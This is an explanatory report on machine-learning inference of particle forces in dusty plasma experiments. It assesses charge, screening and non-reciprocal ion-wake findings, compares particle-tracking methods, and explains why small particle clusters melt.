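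The agreement is much weaker evidence that the charges are correct. The team argues that correct masses suggest that the fitted force has the right overall strength, and therefore that the charges are right too. But the masses depend on the ratio between two particles' accelerations. If the fit underestimated every force by the same proportion, the ratios and the masses would stay the same, but all the charges would be too low. The simulation described below produced an error of this kind.

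Emory University's press release states that "the researchers verified their findings through experiments" but doesn't identify them. This probably refers to the comparison of masses, which Yu and colleagues describe as validation using experimental data alone. The comparison uses the same five recordings that trained the model, and the public dataset contains no further experiments.

### A simulated plasma with known forces

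The correct answers were known in the simulation, unlike in the real experiment. The team simulated 15 particles with an average diameter of 10 micrometres and a standard deviation of 1 micrometre. It gave each particle a charge proportional to its diameter, as the standard theory predicts, and used the same screening length for every pair. To represent the ion wake, it placed a cloud of positive charge below each particle, with half the magnitude of the particle's charge.

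The team chose the other settings so that the motion looked like the real recordings, added the random position errors of 5 micrometres described earlier, and trained the model on the result. The model reached an R² of 0.9989. The masses from both methods agreed closely with the true ones, and the other results were mixed:

| Quantity | True value | Recovered value |
|---|---|---|
| Power of mass to which charge is proportional | 0.33 | 0.31 |
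| Size of charge | Known for each particle | About 5–10% too low |
| Screening length | 0.80 mm | 0.48–0.52 mm |

The learned force was within 10% of the true one. The typical error in the total acceleration, calculated from the R² of 0.9989, was 3.3%, so the error in one part can be larger than the error in the total.

The charges came out too low because the fit underestimated the strength of the force. For one pair, the paper's supplement gives a fitted strength of 89 mm³/s² and a true value of 103 mm³/s². Charge is proportional to the square root of the strength, so the fitted charge is about 7% too low. A caption in the same supplement gives the fitted strength as 97 mm³/s², which would reduce the error to 3%.

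The large error in screening length has a different cause. The model learned the force fairly well, but the formula that the team fitted to it describes two charged particles without wakes. A neighbour's wake attracts a particle, which cancels a larger share of the repulsion at long range. If the wake is assumed to be 0.4 millimetres below the particle and screening is ignored, then for two particles at the same height it cancels about 11% of the repulsion at a separation of 0.3 millimetres and 43% at 1.2 millimetres. The total force therefore falls more steeply with distance, which the formula can reproduce only with a shorter screening length.

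The simulation also helps to judge the tracking. With simulated tracking errors of 5 micrometres, the model left 0.11% of the variance unexplained. In the real runs it left 0.37% to 0.88%, or three to eight times as much. The difference may have come from tracking errors that were larger or less like a bell curve, fluctuations in the plasma, or forces that the model doesn't include. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish between these causes.

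In the simulation, forces acted between pairs of particles and every wake had the same shape. The test therefore shows that the method can recover forces of this kind from data of roughly this quality, but not that real wakes behave in the same way.

### Non-reciprocal forces

The clearest finding is that the force between two particles depends on which is higher. In the earlier example of two nearly identical particles, the imbalance was clear when they were less than about 0.6 millimetres apart.

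The model did not require this result, since the network could have learned equal and opposite forces at every height if the data had supported them. But when two particles have the same height and size identifier, the network receives identical inputs for both and must predict equal forces. The balanced forces between the nearly identical pair at equal heights are therefore mostly a consequence of the design. The balance between particles of different sizes is better evidence, because the network could have predicted unequal forces for them.

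The model had less data on the attraction than on the two-to-one imbalance, because the two particles were less often at the heights where the attraction applies. Both particles had an average height of about 0.23 millimetres, on a scale whose zero is near the middle of the group, and a typical particle in that run had a standard deviation of 0.12 millimetres. The imbalance applies at heights of 0.15 and 0.30 millimetres, which the particles often reached. The attraction applies at 0.05 and 0.35 millimetres, about 1.5 standard deviations below the average and 1 above it (calculated from the published heights). Other particles of similar size also contributed data.

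The direction of the effect agrees with the theory of ion wakes and with earlier experiments. The detailed curve is new, and the comparison of masses supports it only indirectly.

### How charge depends on mass

To test the standard theory of charging, the team fitted

charge ∝ massᵖ

to the particles in each run, at a height of 0.03 millimetres. The standard theory predicts that p is 0.33. The fitted values ranged from 0.30 to 0.80 and increased with gas pressure. In terms of radius, the charge grew as the radius to a power of between 0.9 and 2.4. An earlier conference abstract by Yu, *Infer force laws in many-body dusty plasma systems*, had reported a single value of 0.74.

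The lowest value of p, from the 15-particle run at 0.75 pascals, is close to the standard prediction. The runs at higher pressure disagree with it, especially the 18-particle run at 1.20 pascals. With p equal to 0.80, a sphere 12.8 micrometres wide would carry 2.1 times as much charge as one 9.46 micrometres wide, whereas the standard theory predicts 1.4 times as much. Based on the manufacturer's masses, the measured ratio would have to be about 50% too high for the theory to be right, far more than the errors in the simulation.

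Height could cause such an error. Large particles float lower, where every particle carries more charge, so mistaking the effect of height for an effect of size would make the estimate of p too high. In the earlier example, the force between two similar particles more than doubled over 0.2 millimetres of height, which corresponds to at least 40% more charge on each, not much less than the error needed.

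To separate the two effects, the model needs small and large particles at the same heights, which was uncommon even in the 15-particle run. The 18-particle run had a vertical spread of only 0.033 millimetres. If its two groups had average heights 0.2 millimetres apart, half the gap in the 15-particle run, the point midway between them would be three standard deviations from either average. The charges at that height would then depend on the network's extrapolation. (The gap is an assumption, and the rest is calculated from it.)

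Some evidence also goes against this explanation. The 9- and 10-particle runs, both at 1.00 pascal, gave the same value of p although their vertical spreads were 0.060 and 0.10 millimetres. If a lack of overlap were inflating p, the 9-particle run should probably have given a higher value. The simulation also gave a p slightly below the true one. But it covered only one set of conditions, and a simulation with as little vertical movement as the 18-particle run would test the explanation more directly.

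The team has no explanation for the high values. Yu and colleagues point out that the obvious candidate, more frequent collisions between ions and gas atoms at higher pressure, should push p below 0.33, because collisions should reduce the charge on larger particles more.

The press release claims more than the data show when it attributes the relationship to the plasma's density and temperature, because the team compared p only with gas pressure.

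### How screening depends on size

In the standard theory, the screening length is a property of the plasma and should be the same for every pair of particles at a given height. The team could not fit its data well under that assumption. In the 15-particle run, the fitted screening length for two large particles was almost three times that for two small ones.

The simulation suggests the method did not create this difference. When every pair had the same true screening length, the fitted values varied by only about 8%, from 0.48 to 0.52 millimetres. Yu and colleagues also cite an experiment on vibrating dust particles, published by Carstensen, Greiner and Piel in 2010, that found a longer screening length for larger particles.

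The cause of the difference is less certain. The simulation showed that a wake can shorten the fitted screening length by about 35%, and the team expects the strength and extent of real wakes to depend on particle size. Large and small particles may therefore differ only in their wakes, and not in how the plasma screens their charges. Even then, the finding that the total force falls off at different rates for different particle sizes would hold.

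But the simulated wake doesn't explain all the fitted screening lengths. Electrons alone should give a length of 1 to 2 millimetres, and a 35% reduction would leave 0.65 to 1.3 millimetres. The fitted value for one pair of small particles was 0.42 millimetres, so real wakes may have a stronger effect than the simulated ones, or the formula may fail in some other way.

The magnet under the particles is another possible influence. Shu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a similar magnet in the same laboratory. In *Nonreciprocal interactions drive intermittent melting of Coulomb clusters*, they argue that a field of 0.04 tesla is far too weak to change the wakes by magnetizing the ions. That argument leaves open whether the field affects the much lighter electrons.

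The comparison between large and small pairs has the same difficulty with height as the comparison of charges. The team made it at a height of 0.03 millimetres, about 0.2 millimetres below the small particles' average. If the small particles' heights followed independent bell curves with the run's typical spread, both members of a pair would be at or below that height in only about 0.2% of scans, or roughly 20 out of 9,880 (this report's calculation). The network had more information than this estimate suggests, because the five smallest spheres form ten such pairs and it was also trained on data from nearby heights. But the result still depends partly on how smoothly the network fills gaps in the data.

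The team fitted its model using separations of up to 1.2 millimetres, and it acknowledges that it cannot accurately measure screening lengths greater than that. The model predicts greater lengths above the sheath, so the team can tell that screening becomes weaker there but not by how much.

### The limits of the formula and the error bars

The curves the network learned differ systematically from the screened force formula, even for particles at the same height. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the wakes. They still consider the formula a good approximation, and they argue that the charges are reliable because the wake's effect becomes negligible as two particles approach each other.

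This argument is reasonable but incomplete. The fits include no separations below 0.3 millimetres, and at that distance the simple wake described above would still cancel about a tenth of the repulsion. An error of this size would matter for the absolute charges, but less for p if it affected large and small particles equally.

The published error bars do not cover this kind of mistake. They show how much the results of the ten models for each run vary, which includes the effects of random differences in training and of changes in the plasma during the recording. Yu and colleagues state that the error bars exclude bias in the model. All ten models have the same structure, and the team fitted the same formula to each, so if an assumption is wrong, all ten can give nearly the same incorrect value.

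Any two models also have eight stretches of data in common, because each was trained on nine of the ten. Repeating the experiment with new particles at the same pressure would give a better idea of the uncertainty.

### When forces involve more than two particles

The model adds up the forces from each neighbour separately. This is correct only if a third particle doesn't change the force between the other two. In a plasma, a third particle can change that force by altering the others' charges and the shapes of their wakes.

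*Inferring force law in many-particle systems using physics-tailored machine learning*, a 2023 conference abstract by Yu, Burton and colleagues, reports that the model fails in some conditions where interactions among several particles govern the forces, but doesn't specify those conditions. The later paper assumes that forces between pairs dominate.

The high scores support that assumption for the five runs. Any effect that the model missed completely must account for less than 1% of the variance, or less than a tenth of the typical acceleration. The model could still have partly captured an effect it wasn't built to include. For example, if neighbours usually crowded around a particle in the same part of the trap, the network for the surroundings could have learned some of their combined influence.

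### Tests by other researchers

No other laboratory appears to have repeated the Emory measurements. In March 2026, Howe, Matthews and colleagues at Auburn and Baylor universities discussed the work in *Sparse identification of effective microparticle interaction potential in dusty plasma*, which tested a different method on simulated pairs of particles. They praised the Emory team's treatment of non-reciprocal forces but did not reanalyse its data.

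They produced 100 candidate models of a known force and compared each model's prediction error with how far its equation was from the true one. The two were uncorrelated, so a model that predicted the data slightly better was no more likely to have the right equation.

This is a reason for caution about relying on R², but it doesn't apply directly to the Emory study. Howe and colleagues compared their predictions with rates of change calculated directly from the positions, and noise in those rates may have hidden real differences between the models. The Emory team's method smooths out much of this noise by comparing forces with accelerations over a short time window. The mass comparison also tests something other than prediction.

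The study by Shu and colleagues provides further evidence that non-reciprocal forces matter. They filmed clusters of 2, 3, 7 and 18 particles that spent most of their time as orderly rotating crystals but occasionally burst into disorder. Their simulations with non-reciprocal forces reproduced these bursts. Adding more random noise instead only made the particles jiggle more.

Yu and Burton are among the authors, so this is not an independent check. The particles in these experiments were also nearly identical in size, so the results cannot show how charge or screening depends on size.

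## Limits of the method and the alternatives

Scanning a laser sheet suits experiments with a few fast particles that researchers need to follow individually for a long time. Other methods work better for dense clouds and for experiments where only the average flow or particle arrangement matters.

In 2023 Yu and Burton compared their method with the alternatives:

| Method | Typical use | Reported range |
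|---|---|---|
| Emory laser-sheet scanning | Long paths of individual particles | 1–30 particles for 10,000 scans or more, in 1–10 cubic centimetres |
| Stereoscopic cameras | Short paths of particles in dense clouds | 30–50 images, in 10–100 cubic millimetres |
| Velocity-field imaging | Average motion of groups of particles | No individual paths |
| Earlier laser-sheet scanning | Structure of nearly still clouds | Usually 1 scan per second or less, 15 at most |

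The first two rows differ partly because 15 well-separated particles are much easier to follow than a dense cloud. The difference in volume mattered little for the force laws, because the particles in those runs moved through a region of about 10 × 10 × 1 millimetres, or 100 cubic millimetres, which is within the range given for stereoscopic cameras. The length of the paths mattered more, because at 200 positions per second, 50 positions cover a quarter of a second, or about half a turn around the centre.

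### Stereoscopic cameras

Stereoscopy locates a particle by viewing it from at least two directions. Each camera gives a line on which the particle must lie, and the particle is where the lines cross. *A simple experiment for observing clustering and dynamics of coalescing particles* (2026) describes a stereoscopic system that uses three high-speed cameras to follow droplets in turbulent air. Its software finds the crossing points in each image, then links them over time.

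When several cameras are used, it is difficult to match each spot in one camera's image to the right spot in another's. Suppose two particles are at the same height, and two cameras view them from the side at right angles. One camera shows particles at x = 1 and x = 2, and the other shows them at y = 1 and y = 2. The images would be the same whether the particles were at (1, 1) and (2, 2) or at (1, 2) and (2, 1). Researchers call the false positions ghost particles.

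Adding cameras helps but does not always remove the ambiguity. *3D particle tracking velocimetry using dynamic discrete tomography* (Alpers, Moseev and colleagues, 2015) cites a mathematical result that n + 1 views guarantee a unique answer for n particles, so the guarantee for 15 particles would require 16 views. Fewer are often enough in practice. Adding views also makes the calculation harder. Computers can solve the two-view problem efficiently, but with three or more views it is at least as hard as the travelling salesman problem, the famously difficult task of finding the shortest route between many cities, though small cases remain manageable.

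Knowing that particles move only a short distance between images doesn't always help either. Alpers and colleagues give an example in which two different sets of paths match every image and obey the same speed limit, so the software could follow a particle that doesn't exist.

A laser sheet avoids this problem because a particle's height comes from the moment it lights up, so there is no second view to match.

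Stereoscopy might still have worked for the force-law experiments, with one camera looking down, another looking from the side, and software matching particles by the horizontal coordinate that both cameras record. In the 15-particle run, only one or two of the 105 possible pairs would typically be within a pixel of each other along that coordinate at any moment. This estimate uses the published spread and assumes that pixels are 0.05 millimetres wide and that all particles move around the same centre. The software could usually tell the particles in those pairs apart by using their earlier positions.

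Stereoscopy also needs far fewer images. *Control of collective activity to crystallize an oscillator gas* (2026) describes an experiment with two synchronized cameras, one directly above the particles and one at 45 degrees, each taking 350 images per second. Each pair of images can give a three-dimensional position, so the cameras can record up to 350 positions per second. The Emory camera took 8,000 images per second to record 200 positions per second.

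Tracking with several cameras requires the experimenter to calibrate and synchronize them, which *3D tracking of Plankton with single-camera stereoscopy* (2025) describes as potentially costly and electronically complex. The study's device records the different views with a single camera, but its developers designed it for plankton in a narrow channel, not for dusty plasmas.

Stereoscopy has also been proposed for COMPACT, a planned laboratory on the International Space Station. Without gravity, particles spread through most of the plasma chamber instead of settling into a thin layer. Thoma, Thomas and colleagues (2023), in *Complex plasma research under microgravity conditions*, propose a stereoscopic system that would measure the particles' three-dimensional motion in real time, providing data that earlier dusty plasma facilities on the station never obtained. COMPACT was still at the feasibility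 stage when they wrote.

### Velocity fields and slower scans

Velocity-field imaging, or particle image velocimetry, averages the motion in each small region of the image. If two particles in the same region push each other apart at equal speeds, their average velocity is zero and the effect of the force disappears from the data.

The averages are more useful for studying the flow itself. *Observation of Kolmogorov turbulence due to multiscale vortices in dusty plasma experiments* (2024) used velocity fields to study a swirling cloud of kaolin, a fine clay. The researchers also tracked individual particles in at least two of their datasets to check the velocity fields.

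Slow scanning remains useful for mapping how particles are arranged. For *Structural States of Filamentary Microgravity Dusty Plasma* (2025), the cameras and laser sheet moved together across a cloud in microgravity. The researchers then removed detections that were too close to another particle in the next few images, to avoid counting any particle twice.

This approach would not work for the force-law experiments. At 15 scans per second, a particle circling 3 millimetres from the centre twice a second would move about 2.5 millimetres between scans (calculated here). That is twice the largest separation used to fit the force law, so the software could easily confuse it with another particle.

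### Neural networks for finding particles

Neural networks can take over two parts of the tracking, one of which is reconstructing three-dimensional positions from several cameras. Yu and Burton describe how researchers simulate the spots of light that particles would produce, then train a network to turn the cameras' images into positions. Their figure of 30 to 50 images for dense clouds includes this approach.

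The other is finding the particles in each image, which Trackpy does in the Emory experiments. In *Multi-Particle Tracking in Complex Plasmas Using a Simplified and Compact U-Net*, Dormagen, Klein and colleagues (2024) compared Trackpy with several versions of the U-Net, a type of network that labels each pixel as particle or background. They used simulated images, so they knew every particle's true position.

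In very noisy images, the full-size U-Net found about 87% of the particles and made few false detections. Trackpy found more of the particles but also reported many that weren't there. In clearer images, the U-Net found more of the particles than Trackpy but made more false detections. Trackpy's settings needed adjusting for each noise level. The two smallest networks took roughly half as long as the other methods.

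The networks were less convincing on real images from an aircraft flight that briefly simulated weightlessness. The researchers did not know the particles' true positions, but 19% of a small network's detections were missing from the full-size network's results. Both networks also marked particles where there appeared to be none, mostly near the edges of the image.

False detections would be easier to notice in the Emory experiments, where the number of particles is small and known. But Dormagen and colleagues worked with two-dimensional images and left three-dimensional reconstruction for later, so their results don't show whether a U-Net would improve the Emory data.

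A shortage of labelled images has limited progress since then. The April 2026 version of *DustNET*, whose authors include Burton and Nemenman, notes that dusty plasma researchers have not yet adopted many of the latest machine-learning methods. It proposes a shared collection of experimental, simulated and AI-generated data for training and testing them. This could also make tracking methods easier to compare, since research groups now test them on different recordings.

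### Camera speed and computing time

A thicker cloud needs more slices, and so a faster camera. With slices 0.1 millimetres apart, a sweep of 10 millimetres needs 100 slices. At 200 scans per second, the camera would have to take 20,000 images per second, and each image would receive less light than in the force-law runs.

Limited camera speed also hinders learning the vertical forces. During the learning method's window of 16 time steps, a particle completes about a sixth of a turn around the centre but two vertical oscillations. Particles oscillate vertically 25 times per second, so shortening the window to a sixth of an oscillation would require about 2,500 scans per second, or 100,000 images per second at 40 slices per scan. The fastest rate the group has reported is 500 scans per second.

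Slower vertical motion would make this easier. The particles in the 0.1-pascal experiment bobbed about 3.9 times a second, so by the same reasoning about 390 scans per second would be enough. Those particles moved much further vertically, however, and would need a taller sweep. (The scan rates are calculated here and assume that the window keeps its 16 steps.)

Computing time is another obstacle. Yu and colleagues report that training time grows with the square of the number of particles, because the model calculates the force between every pair. Burton and Nemenman plan to study a laboratory system of 2,000 particles, for which training would take almost 18,000 times as long as for 15, if the recordings were equally long.

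Recordings of many particles might not need to be long, since 2,000 particles produce about as many positions in 0.4 seconds as 15 particles produce in 49 seconds. The model could also leave out distant pairs, because the plasma greatly weakens the force between them. How much this would reduce accuracy depends on how far the wakes reach.

### Particles that swap identities

Trackpy may mix up two particles that come within two voxels (three-dimensional pixels) of each other. With pixels of 0.05 millimetres and slices 0.1 millimetres apart, two voxels are 0.1 millimetres horizontally and 0.2 millimetres vertically.

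Close encounters between particles should be rare in a small group because the particles usually repel each other. They become more common in a crowded cloud, because doubling the number of particles in the same volume roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could come close.

Trackpy has trouble when two spots merge because it locates particles in each scan separately and doesn't use the previous scan to determine that there should be two. Yu and Burton suggest the shake-the-box algorithm instead. It predicts each particle's next position from its path so far, then shifts that position slightly until a simulated image matches the real one. It therefore starts with two predicted positions even where the particles' light overlaps. Researchers developed it for recordings of fluids made with several cameras, so the Emory group would have to adapt it to slices from one camera.

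Another remedy is to re-identify the particles after they separate. Yu and Burton suggest comparing each particle's average brightness, kinetic energy and height before and after the encounter. This should work well for a large and a small particle from the 15-particle run, whose average heights differ by about 0.4 millimetres. It would fail for the two nearly identical particles described earlier, whose average heights differ by only 0.002 millimetres. Swapping those two would hardly change their size identifiers but could still create a false acceleration at the moment of the swap.

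The group was still using a customized version of Trackpy in its 2026 study of melting clusters.

### Why small clusters melt

In that study, Shu and colleagues used the scanning system to find out why the clusters of 2, 3, 7 and 18 nearly identical particles described earlier suddenly became disordered. They took 40 slices per scan at 100 to 500 scans per second, which required 4,000 to 20,000 images per second. A flat copper ring on the electrode helped confine the particles.

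The bursts of disorder were typically tens of seconds apart. In the clusters of 2, 3 and 7, each burst began with a "breathing" motion, in which the particles moved towards the centre and away from it together. (The central particle of the seven did not take part.)

Measuring the vertical motion showed where the energy came from. In the three-particle cluster, the breathing had a frequency of 7.42 cycles per second, and the whole cluster bobbed up and down at 14.57, nearly twice as often. The particles' charge changes with height, so the bobbing repeatedly strengthens and weakens the repulsion between them. When this happens at twice the breathing frequency, it can make the breathing grow, much as a person standing on a swing can build up its motion by crouching and rising twice in each full swing. The researchers found the two-to-one ratio in every experiment where a cluster melted and in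 none where it stayed orderly.

This effect usually limits itself, because the breathing frequency shifts as the movements get larger and the two motions fall out of step. In the experiments, however, both motions kept growing until the cluster melted. The vertical record also contained a second, smaller peak at about half the bobbing frequency, which matches the breathing frequency, so the breathing was also driving the cluster up and down.

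Ion wakes can move the cluster's centre of mass. When the particles move closer together, each is drawn more strongly towards the wakes below its neighbours, which pulls the whole cluster down. Equal and opposite forces between particles cannot have this effect because they add up to zero.

Shu and colleagues describe the feedback with two equations:

x″ + ω₁²(1 + εz)x + γx′ = 0

z″ + ω₂²z + γz′ = a cos(ω₂t) + f(x)

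Here x is the size of the breathing displacement, z is the height of the cluster relative to its resting position, and primes denote rates of change over time. The breathing and bobbing have natural angular frequencies ω₁ and ω₂, and γ is the drag. The number ε describes how strongly height affects the breathing, a is the strength of outside disturbances, and f(x) is the vertical pull from the wakes. For small movements,

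f(x) = f₁x + f₂x²

The first term varies at the breathing frequency and produces the smaller peak. Squaring an oscillation doubles its frequency, so the second term pushes the cluster at about twice the breathing frequency, which is the frequency at which it naturally bobs. Stronger bobbing then amplifies the breathing. In the model, the growth rate increases with the square of the breathing amplitude, which would explain why the melting is so abrupt.

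The smaller peak is the main experimental evidence for this explanation, because the researchers did not measure the vertical pull directly. Their simulations also support it, since a simulated cluster showed the peak only when wakes were included. Without wakes, melting required unrealistically strong random disturbances. But the simulated wakes had a fixed shape, and the simulation left out the charge that a particle can lose inside a neighbour's wake.

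The 18-particle cluster also tests this explanation, because its inner and outer particles breathed in opposite directions and so did not all move closer together at once. The explanation predicts no strong downward pull here, and the researchers found no smaller peak. The cluster still melted, but less violently.

An overhead camera would have recorded the breathing but missed the vertical motion that explains it. The older scanning systems would have been too slow. At 15 scans per second, bobbing at 14.57 cycles per second would look like a slow oscillation at 0.43 cycles per second. The lowest scan rate in this study, 100 per second, gives about seven positions per oscillation. The 0.43 and seven figures are this report's calculations.

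The mechanism may not explain melting in larger systems. Shu and colleagues note that in earlier experiments with hundreds of particles, differences in particle size were enough to trigger similar bursts without non-reciprocal forces.

Having more than nine particles does not guarantee the constant, varied motion needed to learn forces. The 18-particle cluster spent most of its time as a crystal, although the particles in the 18-particle force-law run, with their mixture of sizes, moved enough to train the model.
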